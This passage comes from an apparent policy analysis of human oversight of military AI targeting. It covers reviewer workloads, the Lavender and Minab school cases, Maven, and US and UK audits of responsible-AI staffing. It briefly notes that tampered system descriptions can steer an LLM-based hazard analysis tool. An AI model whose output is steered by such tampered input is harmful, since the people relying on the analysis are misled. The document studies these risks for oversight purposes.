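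The tool may also share blind spots with the system it is helping to assess. This is most likely when both use the same language model, because a subject missing from its training data may be missing from both the system's advice and the tool's hazard list. Using another company's model should help, but companies train their models on much of the same public text. Operators' experience and unpublished incident reports are better sources of hazards that this text leaves out. An army could test the tool on an older system whose accidents were never made public and see which of those accidents it predicts.

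Secrecy limits which tools an army can use. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes using AI to draft a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis in a US government cloud. The tool retrieved engineering data successfully, but the limited choice of models and immature software held back its performance. Classified military data would probably limit the choice of models further. An enemy can also use a hazard list to work out how to defeat a system, so the list may need protection even if the system's description is public.

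An army could run a smaller model on its own computers. EdgeRunner develops military models that work without an internet connection, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an article based largely on an interview with the company's chief executive. Alternatively, analysts could give a public model a generic description, such as "software that labels vehicles in aerial video". The hazards it listed would be less specific, and operators with the right clearance would have to add the details.

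Finally, a well-written document can be mistaken for a thorough analysis. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared nine sets of engineering documents from three language models with experts' work. It found three types of failure in the set that an automatic measure had rated most like the human writing. Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* cites a CNN report that a US intelligence analyst used AI to identify a Chinese ship's cargo and wrongly concluded that it included parts for a nuclear weapon. The military was preparing to board the ship before anyone established that the analyst's conclusion was false.

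Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that every entry from a tool should include its sources, its assumptions and the status of its human review. Assessors can then reject any entry without evidence. The tool also needs a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found hazards including unlogged requests to the model, reports sent out with unresolved errors and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. An army should therefore keep the system description, the instructions, the model version and the original output.

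Even so, as Siddique points out, a hazard table that people thought through can look identical to one they merely approved. To tell which they have, a risk owner should ask for the dated list of hazards that operators and analysts made before they used the tool. If there isn't one, the operators should make their own list without looking at the tool's, and the risk owner should wait for it before signing.

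## Can the process keep pace with wartime operations?

Human-centred risk management can keep pace with a war if armed forces complete most of it before the fighting starts. At the highest rates reported in 2026, people can't look closely at every AI recommendation unless an army employs many more reviewers. Nobody has time to review the interception of a missile that is seconds away. But many of an army's targets, especially at the start of a war, are buildings it has known about for years, so a shortage of time to check those is partly its own choice.

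### The case for moving fast

Critics of careful assessment argue that an enemy won't wait for it. While an army interviews operators and repeats its tests, its soldiers fight with older tools, and an opponent that skips these steps may strike first. A slow assessment can also be out of date by the time it ends, because AI companies release new models every few months.

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made this case in the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. The strategy says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", alongside the 30-day deadline for adopting new models and the board that can waive test requirements. One project is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying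 out the kill chain (the steps between finding a target and attacking it). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks".

Officials are right that delay can lead to deaths, but the strategy calls for speed with every system. Moving fast may be safer for a tool that detects attacking drones but more dangerous for software that lists buildings to bomb. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but its public text includes no measure of wrong recommendations or civilian harm. Its plan to get new tools into operators' hands and collect their feedback "within days not years" would suit human-centred assessment well.

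The waiver board can't set aside duties that are written into law. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, points out that the defence act for 2026 imposes binding duties alongside the order to hurry.

In War on the Rocks, Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry agree with advocates of speed that removing the old barriers was long overdue, but they call it insufficient without the staff, policies and infrastructure to evaluate what the department deploys. They argue that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it.

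Some commanders are cautious about AI for practical reasons. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. He expects AI to help identify targets, but wants operators to be confident that force will be used only where they intend. Helen Toner of Georgetown University says in the same article that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire and misidentified targets. Commanders may therefore ask for another test to help a mission succeed, even when officials want to skip it for the same reason.

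### How fast was Maven in the Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan and coordinate strikes. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

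Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true, but human control over the final decision protects civilians only if the person deciding has enough time and information to overrule the AI.

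AI also saved time outside target selection. National Herald reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that AI had helped to lower the classification of intelligence quickly, so that drone operators could see it sooner. A mistake in lowering classification might reveal a secret, so this work calls for different checks from those on a target list.

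### What can a reviewer check in 20 seconds?

The number of reviewers an army needs follows from a short formula:

reviewers = N × t / (60 × h)

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many recommendations arrive each day, how long each review takes, and how many hours each reviewer works. At ten minutes each, 1,000 recommendations a day take 167 hours to review, which requires 21 people working eight hours each. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in under six hours.

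The table also includes the Iran war's average of 342 strikes a day, based on 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day. Maven has made the higher rate possible, according to a book that Kane and Chaudhry cite.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Reviewer-hours | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
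| 342 | 10 minutes | 57 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 10 minutes | 833 | 105 |

These figures are minimums because reviewers need breaks and also have to examine the recommendations they reject. An independent second check doubles the number of reviewers. Even so, 42 trained people is a small staff for a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day.

In 20 seconds, a reviewer can read the label, glance at one image and see whether the coordinates match the map. The reviewer may catch a duplicate or a target plotted in the sea, but has no time to check how old the image is or whether another database contradicts the label.

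In ten minutes, a reviewer can open a recent image, compare it with an older one and search a second source, if they have access to them. Finding out who is inside a building takes longer, and somebody may have to watch it for hours or days. A larger review team can't do this without a drone or another sensor.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch two of them when they spend 20 seconds on each recommendation but 12 when they spend ten minutes. The longer check takes 161 more hours and stops ten more wrongful attacks, so preventing each one takes about 16 hours of a reviewer's time, or two working days. These figures are invented, but an army can measure its own catch rates by hiding known errors in exercises and varying the time limit.

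### The disputed accounts from Gaza

The 20-second figure comes from the war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their accounts with The Guardian. They said Lavender had at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army approved its wide use after finding a sample of the list to be 90% accurate. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and adding no value except as a "stamp of approval". Another source defended the practice, saying that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant thoroughly.

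The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It said the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions.

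The officers described what they did, while much of the military's reply describes what its rules require. Even where the rules call for an independent examination, an officer under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on it. Time-stamped logs could show how long reviewers looked at each file and what they opened, but the public has only the officers' testimony and the military's denial.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. A person who approves every name corrects none of those errors. An officer who reviewed 60 names in an eight-hour shift, with no other duties, could have spent eight minutes on each, so the testimony doesn't show that officers had only 20 seconds per name. The officers also described pressure to produce more targets, which can shorten a review even when there is time for a longer one.

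### What do investigators know about the Minab school?

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, although published counts vary. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg. It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

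The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets.

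The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to settle the target list. Staff had spent hours on such lists in earlier conflicts, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Some Central Command personnel also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

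The table separates the main claims by how much evidence supports them.

| Claim | Who supports it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | UN investigators and officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry | By late September, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting database was out of date | The same officials, and satellite images that show the changes | Why nobody corrected it |
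| The site passed through Maven and became a recommended target for the first day | Officials involved in the inquiry | What the software added to the recommendation |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | The same officials | How many staff did so, and whether a warning would have stopped the strike |
| An AI system chose the school by itself | No official known to have seen the evidence | Whether there is any basis for the claim |

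The allegation that an algorithm identified the target, recounted by Cole and Wilkinson, therefore goes further than the officials' accounts. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions an AI-generated target list that included the school but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In a letter to the president, two senior House Democrats cited Minab as an example of AI misuse, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The letter asked for information and presented no findings.

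UN investigators found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, a finding that holds whether software or a person first proposed the site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly criticises limiting the debate to whether an AI mistook the school for a target, since this leaves out the people and databases around the software.

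A congressional hearing on 16 September added arguments about oversight, but no findings about the strike. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

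The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its report. In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). A House bill would require the department to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline may have little effect while the department describes the investigation as ongoing. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

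### Was there really no time to check?

Minab is weak evidence for the claim that war leaves no time for assessment. The school was a fixed site, the United States chose when to attack, and its analysts had about seven years to correct the record after one of them noticed the changes. The rush in February removed late chances to catch an existing error.

The Pentagon had also reduced the number of people who might have caught it. Hegseth dismantled most of its civilian harm teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, checking the full list of 1,000 would take ten people just over two eight-hour days and one person about 21. No one from the team reviewed the site. Commanders had not included the team in planning, and its review was routine but not mandatory. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

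Supporters of the fast opening can argue that it was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which might have saved American and Israeli lives. But this doesn't explain why a school had to be on the first day's list. Leaving out every site without a recent check would have removed an unknown number of targets from the first wave, and some of them could have waited a day.

A faster supply of targets also does not guarantee a better result. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but O'Connor writes that Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses in September, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that it often comes from false assumptions that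 nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

The objection is much stronger for targets that move or shoot back. A missile launcher may leave its hiding place for only a few minutes, and a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. In a war between major powers, an army might face thousands of such cases while jamming cuts its links to headquarters. A ten-minute review would then often finish too late for anyone to act.

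*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post on the website of Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), reaches a similar view from a security perspective. Its author, Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal, writes that human approval works well in slower, low-risk settings but "may not scale" to systems that assess, decide and act faster than people can respond. Nelson calls it a necessary but temporary safeguard. People also can't catch manipulated data that they can't see, so Nelson wants systems to be tested under realistic stress and to be able to pass the decisions that really matter to a person. This handover is hard to build because the system has to identify which decisions those are.

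### What can an army settle before a war?

An army can assess a type of use in peacetime, before it knows the place or the enemy. One example is software that proposes fixed buildings as targets from stored intelligence. Old records are an obvious hazard for any such system. Analysts could have identified that hazard years before the Iran war, without knowing anything about Minab.

They could also have asked Central Command's staff what they thought Maven checked for them. Some would apparently have said that it flagged old data, and the supplier could have replied that it was not meant to do this. A half-hour conversation might have exposed the misunderstanding. The army could then have bought that function, assigned the check to a named person, or trained staff not to expect it.

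The assessment should cover the task as well as the model, because models now change faster than tasks do. Since May, the Pentagon has had eight suppliers of advanced AI for its most secret networks, up from one. A rule requiring a recent image of every building applies to all their models, but each model needs its own tests.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces can't maintain their present form of human oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. It recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgements must stay with people. Air defence is the nearest precedent, since people set narrow limits in advance and the system completes an attack within them. Such limits also need adjusting for each war, as Patriot's overly broad criteria showed in 2003.

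For a targeting system, useful limits might include these:

- The software can't propose a building without an image from the past 30 days.
- A reviewer must record what the building is used for now, and how they know.
- The daily list can't be longer than the reviewers can check in the agreed time.

The last limit ties the pace of attack to the number of reviewers. Ten reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can check 480 targets in eight hours. A commander who wants 1,000 in that time needs 11 more reviewers or must ask the risk owner to accept shorter checks. The request would at least leave a record that a named person chose speed and accepted the risk.

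### Where should scarce review time go?

Reviewers' time is better used when the gravest cases get more of it. Suppose strikes on 100 of 1,000 recommended targets could cause especially grave harm, for example because the targets are near homes. Giving each of these an hour and each of the other 900 four minutes takes 160 hours, slightly less than the roughly 167 hours the same staff would need to give every target ten minutes.

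Sorting targets into four-minute and one-hour reviews can go wrong when the target record is wrong. A database that listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility might have led to a four-minute review. An army should therefore sort targets using information from outside the target record, such as a civilian map of schools and hospitals or the date of the latest image. If the sources disagree, the target should get the full hour.

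Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the quick pile. If 18 of its 900 recommendations are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 50 at ten minutes each takes just over eight hours, which requires about one more reviewer. The recheck is mainly for detecting a fault in the sorting, since most of the wrong recommendations will be outside the sample.

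Software can help with the checks as well as with the list. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some anomalies. How many it misses is unknown, and it could miss the same things as the original system if both use the same outdated database. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

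### Can a reassessment fit into a few days?

A short reassessment in the war zone can handle a new model, a new task or a surprise from the enemy, if the test cases already exist. In this invented schedule, an army receives an updated model on Monday. Overnight, engineers run the old and new versions on 5,000 stored cases, and the outputs differ in 150. On Tuesday, five operators each review 30 of those 150 cases, which takes an hour at two minutes a case. On Wednesday, the operators and a safety officer agree on any tighter limits, and the risk owner decides whether the unit may use the update.

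Three days would fit within the strategy's 30-day deadline but wouldn't replace a full test. Even if the operators caught every error in the 150 cases, the true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 2%, and the cases don't cover hazards nobody has thought of. The army also needs people to run the test, and the Pentagon's responsible AI division is still short of staff, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

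If there isn't time for even this, the unit can keep the old version, or adopt the new one by the deadline for low-risk work only and wait to use it for choosing targets.

### Does rapid fielding make systems safer?

Quick updates can reduce risk if operators report what goes wrong and developers fix it. But the updates can also introduce new errors before crews have learned to recognise the old ones. An army would need to compare error rates before and after each update to tell which effect is larger.

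Ukraine's drone makers and front-line units have had years of war to learn from each other. The combat experience that Air Force Times reports made developers less willing to hand targeting to a machine. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to the article, Aero Center and other Ukrainian drone makers are wary of it because it could harm civilians. This is a good sign that feedback can restrain a system as well as speed it up, but the evidence comes from the makers' own accounts and includes no rate of wrongful attacks.

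The article also cites Pentagon data from 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has changed since then, so these figures don't describe its performance in Iran. But they show that a real system had the same weakness in bad weather as the invented lorry software.

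Maven's new checking function is a documented case of a quick change after a disaster, but ordinary operator feedback couldn't have prompted it in time. A drone pilot sees a missed target within seconds and can report it that evening, while a targeting team hundreds of kilometres away may never learn that a building was a school unless someone investigates. Rapid feedback therefore tends to correct the failures that operators can see. To find the others, an army has to examine the effects of its strikes and record where it used AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the US department was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it replied that it could not determine whether AI was used. Without that record, developers can update a system every week and still not know whether they are fixing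 the errors that kill people.

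## What must be paid for, and how much of it is in place?

For its risk process to keep pace in wartime, an army has to pay for most of it in peacetime. The largest cost is people's time. Operators leave their duties to help with analysis and tests, specialists design the tests, and other staff monitor systems in use. The United States and Britain have both appointed people and written guidance, but neither has enough qualified staff, according to American auditors and the British officials responsible. Very little public evidence exists on what the whole effort costs or how many errors it prevents.

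### Seven investments

This table lists what an army must pay for to carry out the process. The last column matters most, because a budget can show that an army has bought something but not that it works.

| Investment | What it buys | What drives the cost | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' time away from duty | Hazards that engineers miss, and test results from real crews | How many operators take part, and who covers for them | Their findings change the design, the tests or the operating limits |
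| Human factors and test specialists | Trials that measure the human-machine team | Scarce skills and security clearances | Error rates in service fall within the range the trials predicted |
| Simulators | Rare and dangerous conditions, repeated exactly | Realism, and changes after each software update | Results in the simulator predict results in field exercises |
| Training for operators and commanders | Operators who know which outputs to doubt, and commanders who know when not to use the system | Staff turnover and frequent updates | Crews catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs |
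| Data and reporting systems | Logs, rechecks of accepted outputs, and shared lessons | Secrecy, expert time and rights to the supplier's data | The time from a report to a tested fix gets shorter |
| Integrators | A system that fits the databases, displays and routines already in use | How many other systems it connects to | Developers and operators agree on what the system checks |
| Independent staff with authority to stop or delay | A decision by someone who gains nothing from an early launch | Senior posts, and protection from budget cuts | They have delayed or refused a system, and the delay led to an improvement |

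Some of these are of little use without others. A reporting system is wasted if no specialist reads the reports, and a simulator can't show how well a crew performs unless somebody designs the test and knows the right answers.

### How much operator time does it take?

Commanders may worry most about the first item, so here is an invented budget for the lorry software's first year. The unit has 30 operators, who each work 220 days a year.

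| Activity | Operators | Days each | Operator-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Trial at desks, including training | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Night trial in a simulator | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Monthly half-day sessions with inserted errors | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Half-day sessions after each of four updates | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | | | 212 |

The total is about 3% of the unit's 6,600 working days. If the army doesn't have to repeat the first three activities, the total drops to 120 days in later years, or just under 2%.

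Some weeks would be harder than the average. The desk trial would take two-thirds of the unit away for three days if everyone went at once, so the army would have to stagger it or borrow operators from another unit. Borrowing would also give the trial a wider range of people. An army at war could find even 2% hard to spare, which is another reason to do the larger trials beforehand.

The cost of specialists and simulators is harder to estimate because several projects can share them. An army with one AI system might hire a test specialist for a few months, while an army with 50 needs a permanent team. The cost per system should fall as that team reuses images, questionnaires and simulator scenarios.

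### Why integrators are easy to leave out

Integrators fit an AI system into an organisation's existing equipment and ways of working. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes them as sandwiched between developers, who may know little about military work, and users, who may know little about AI. Good integration goes unnoticed, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or user error, so integration gets little attention or money.

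Two historical cases illustrate how much depends on this work. Aeroplanes had existed since 1903, but no pilot landed one on a moving ship until 1917. Carriers became practical only after further inventions, such as a weighted rope that catches a landing aircraft. In 1942, American codebreakers wanted to confirm that "AF" meant Midway in Japanese code, so the Americans broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported in code that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame the repeated use of one codeword, and think better training for the people using the codes would have led to safer habits.

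The Minab school strike may be a recent example of poor integration, because databases were not connected and staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. An integrator could have looked for both problems by following one target record from the first satellite image to the strike list and asking staff at each stage what they thought the previous stage had checked.

An integrator also needs enough standing to report bad news. According to Müller and colleagues, senior users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and this imbalance of power may lead employees to keep quiet about problems. They recommend treating integration as a complex, safety-critical job, not a junior technical one. Integrators should join before anyone builds the model, receive compulsory induction training, and talk regularly with users while they install and maintain the system.

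This conceptual paper reports no measured results and deals with AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Such advice is harder to test than targeting, because an army can recheck the label a targeting system gives a lorry, but nobody can find out what would have happened if a government had decided differently. The problem of a junior integrator facing a senior user is much the same in both settings.

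### What did the October 2026 audit find?

The best recent evidence on American practice is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review dated 14 October 2026 that Congress requested. It covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. The Pentagon's AI office provides guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The real number is probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), because the AI office was still collecting information.

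GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO compared them with six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. EconoTimes gives the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from ten projects | What remains unclear |
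|---|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not | Whether the four had looked thoroughly |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 said they had none | Whether the projects did the same work under another name |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know | Who would do it, and what they would do with the results |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to | Whether these bodies can stop a project |

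In the first row, a team that has identified risks isn't necessarily running a more dangerous project, since the process is meant to find risks. The four teams that had found none worry me less if their projects were at an early stage, as some of the ten were. But if a target recognition project reaches its first trial with an empty hazard list, its team has almost certainly not looked hard enough.

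The answers are evidence of what can go wrong in a project, but the sample can't show how common any of them are across the department. GAO asked for one project from each component, so a service with dozens of AI projects counts the same as a small agency with a few. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy made speed the priority.

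According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said it couldn't see enough of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. The first problem requires secure computers and approved software, and the second requires better contracts, so more training won't solve either.

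### Three people for 378 uses

Bot Mutiny reports that a 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the Pentagon's AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, which works out to 126 of the 378 reported uses per person. A full staff of ten would still have about 38 each. The Responsible AI division's job is to guide the services, not to check every system itself, so the services need their own specialists even if the division fills the other seven posts.

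The wider programme is also unfinished. In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks to put Responsible AI into practice, and Military Times reports that 29 were incomplete in April 2026. Officials told GAO that one of the first tasks completed was to have each component hire or designate someone to lead the work. This was a sensible start, but much easier than giving each lead a test team.

GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council that coordinates this work and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them.

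An older recommendation better shows how the department responds. GAO had asked it to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. The department will struggle to work out how many more AI specialists it needs if it can't count those it has, so GAO has now suggested that Congress order it to act.

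Outside audits sometimes lead to changes. After a 2022 review by GAO, the department set up an annual check of whether its AI strategy needs updating. In response to guidance issued in March 2024, GAO accepted that this met its recommendation. However, adding a review to a strategy costs far less than recruiting seven people.

### What do the British officers report?

Britain's equivalent is *Laying the Groundwork*, an October 2025 report on the work of its senior officers for responsible AI, known as RAISOs. The UK Ministry of Defence lists 17 organisations that have nominated a RAISO, including the army, navy and air force, the procurement agency, the research laboratory, the UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Having a RAISO in each organisation gives staff a senior person to take problems to.

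These officers are supposed to make sure that their organisations have suitable procedures, training and routes for raising concerns. They don't test, certify or deploy systems, and they can delegate the detailed work, so they depend on other specialists. A shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people was the most significant challenge in all the officers' statements.

The officers also want dedicated support teams. In some organisations, technical experts have helped with Responsible AI alongside their main jobs. This worked well for a few projects but will be harder as the number grows. More than half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority say they aren't using AI yet. Other problems include limited infrastructure and suppliers of uneven quality. An organisation that knows too little about AI to question what a company is selling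 can end up with duplicated work and tools that staff don't adopt.

The report is a self-assessment in which each officer describes their own organisation and the ministry summarises the statements. The officers must have auditable evidence for what they say, but the public report doesn't include it. It also leaves out the number of vacant posts, systems tested with operators and projects stopped. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, which is hard to reconcile with the shortage of experts that every officer reports. The ministry promises to act on the report's recommendations, but the published version has no section that sets them out.

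The British report covers more organisations than GAO's American audit, but GAO is independent of the department it examined and published figures that embarrassed that department. Britain's National Audit Office could ask the 17 organisations GAO's questions, and also ask how many operators took part in the latest test.

Australia has a recent policy but offers less evidence of what it does in practice. The Australian Department of Defence's March 2026 policy covers AI from research to decommissioning, including the most advanced models. It sets out what the department expects of its staff, but not how many people the department has hired to do the work.

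### What does the new British handbook add?

The ministry's Defence AI Centre published its *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (AIPH) in 2026. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes it as a guide to applying JSP 936 at each stage of a system's life. It contains templates, checklists and a map of who should do what, which evidence they need and whom they should tell about a problem. The RAISOs had said that turning general policy into instructions for particular uses was still unfinished, and the handbook addresses that gap.

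Two of the templates are especially relevant. A model card briefly describes an AI model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. A system card covers the whole system and the setting where people use it. The lorry software's model card might record that the software mislabels 4% of civilian lorries in clear winter weather. Its system card should add that operators catch three-quarters of those errors, that nobody has tested the operators on a night shift, and that the unit must turn the labels off in falling snow. A project that fills in only the model card would leave out most of the human-centred evidence.

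The handbook also sorts the people involved into business, technical and user groups, and stresses that all three are needed. Developers must consider whether people can use the system easily and whether a better design would reduce the need for training. The army pays for a clearer display only once, and it can save money every year by reducing the training that new operators need.

Whittaker wrote that the section on law, ethics and governance was still being developed. The handbook doesn't expect suppliers to appoint a RAISO, though many have someone in a similar role. A contract should name that person so that an operator's report goes to a specific person at the company.

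### Does the spending pay for itself?

The best-known claim of savings concerns the Comanche, a US Army scout helicopter. Supporters of MANPRINT, the army's early human factors programme, have credited the programme with saving billions of dollars on this aircraft, but these savings were forecast over the helicopter's years in service, for example from needing fewer people to maintain it. The army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service, so nobody could compare the forecast with actual costs.

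Such a forecast depends on how many helicopters the army buys. Suppose, using invented figures, that a design change means each helicopter needs one mechanic fewer, a mechanic costs $60,000 a year, and the army plans to fly 1,000 helicopters for 20 years. The forecast saving is $1.2 billion. If the army buys only 100, the saving falls to $120 million, and if it buys none, the saving is zero. The forecast also depends on a guess about what the design would have looked like without the human factors team. The billions in forecast savings are therefore weak evidence for a similar return on AI, even if the Comanche's design changes were good.

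Risk owners could instead ask what it costs to prevent one serious error. In the lorry case, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.05 per unit each winter. Suppose training and monitoring would halve this number and cost $400,000 a year for shared staff and materials, plus $20,000 for each unit.

| Units | Yearly cost | Wrongful attacks prevented a year | Cost for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
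| 1 | $420,000 | 0.025 | $16.8 million |
| 10 | $600,000 | 0.25 | $2.4 million |

Sharing the programme among ten units makes it seven times as cost-effective. But if it prevents only a tenth of the attacks instead of half, the cost for ten units rises to $12 million per attack prevented. This figure depends heavily on how well the programme works, which an army can learn only by measuring errors before and after it starts. Calculating the cost per attack prevented avoids putting a price on a driver's life, though whoever sets the budget still has to decide the most they would pay to prevent an attack.

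Both defence ministries also claim that careful work speeds up adoption. According to GAO, the Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI overcomes hesitancy by building trust. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) says that considering ethics early helps teams anticipate obstacles, and that responsible processes increase assurance between NATO allies. A year later the ministry reported that the directive had given project teams more confidence to proceed. The argument is plausible, because soldiers tend to ignore tools they don't trust, but neither ministry supports it with figures. They could test it by comparing how long similar projects take to reach service and how many operators still use each system six months later.

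There is a little evidence that the work changes what projects do. The technology company Kainos ran workshops on ethics and harm for British defence projects. Kainos reports in *Kainos and Dstl partner to implement AI ethical principles in Defence* that the results typically informed the system's testing strategy, and that the workshops led teams to write model cards and explanations of their data. A changed test plan is a useful early sign, but Kainos was describing its own work, and the account doesn't establish that the new tests found more faults.

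### Is AI training worth the money?

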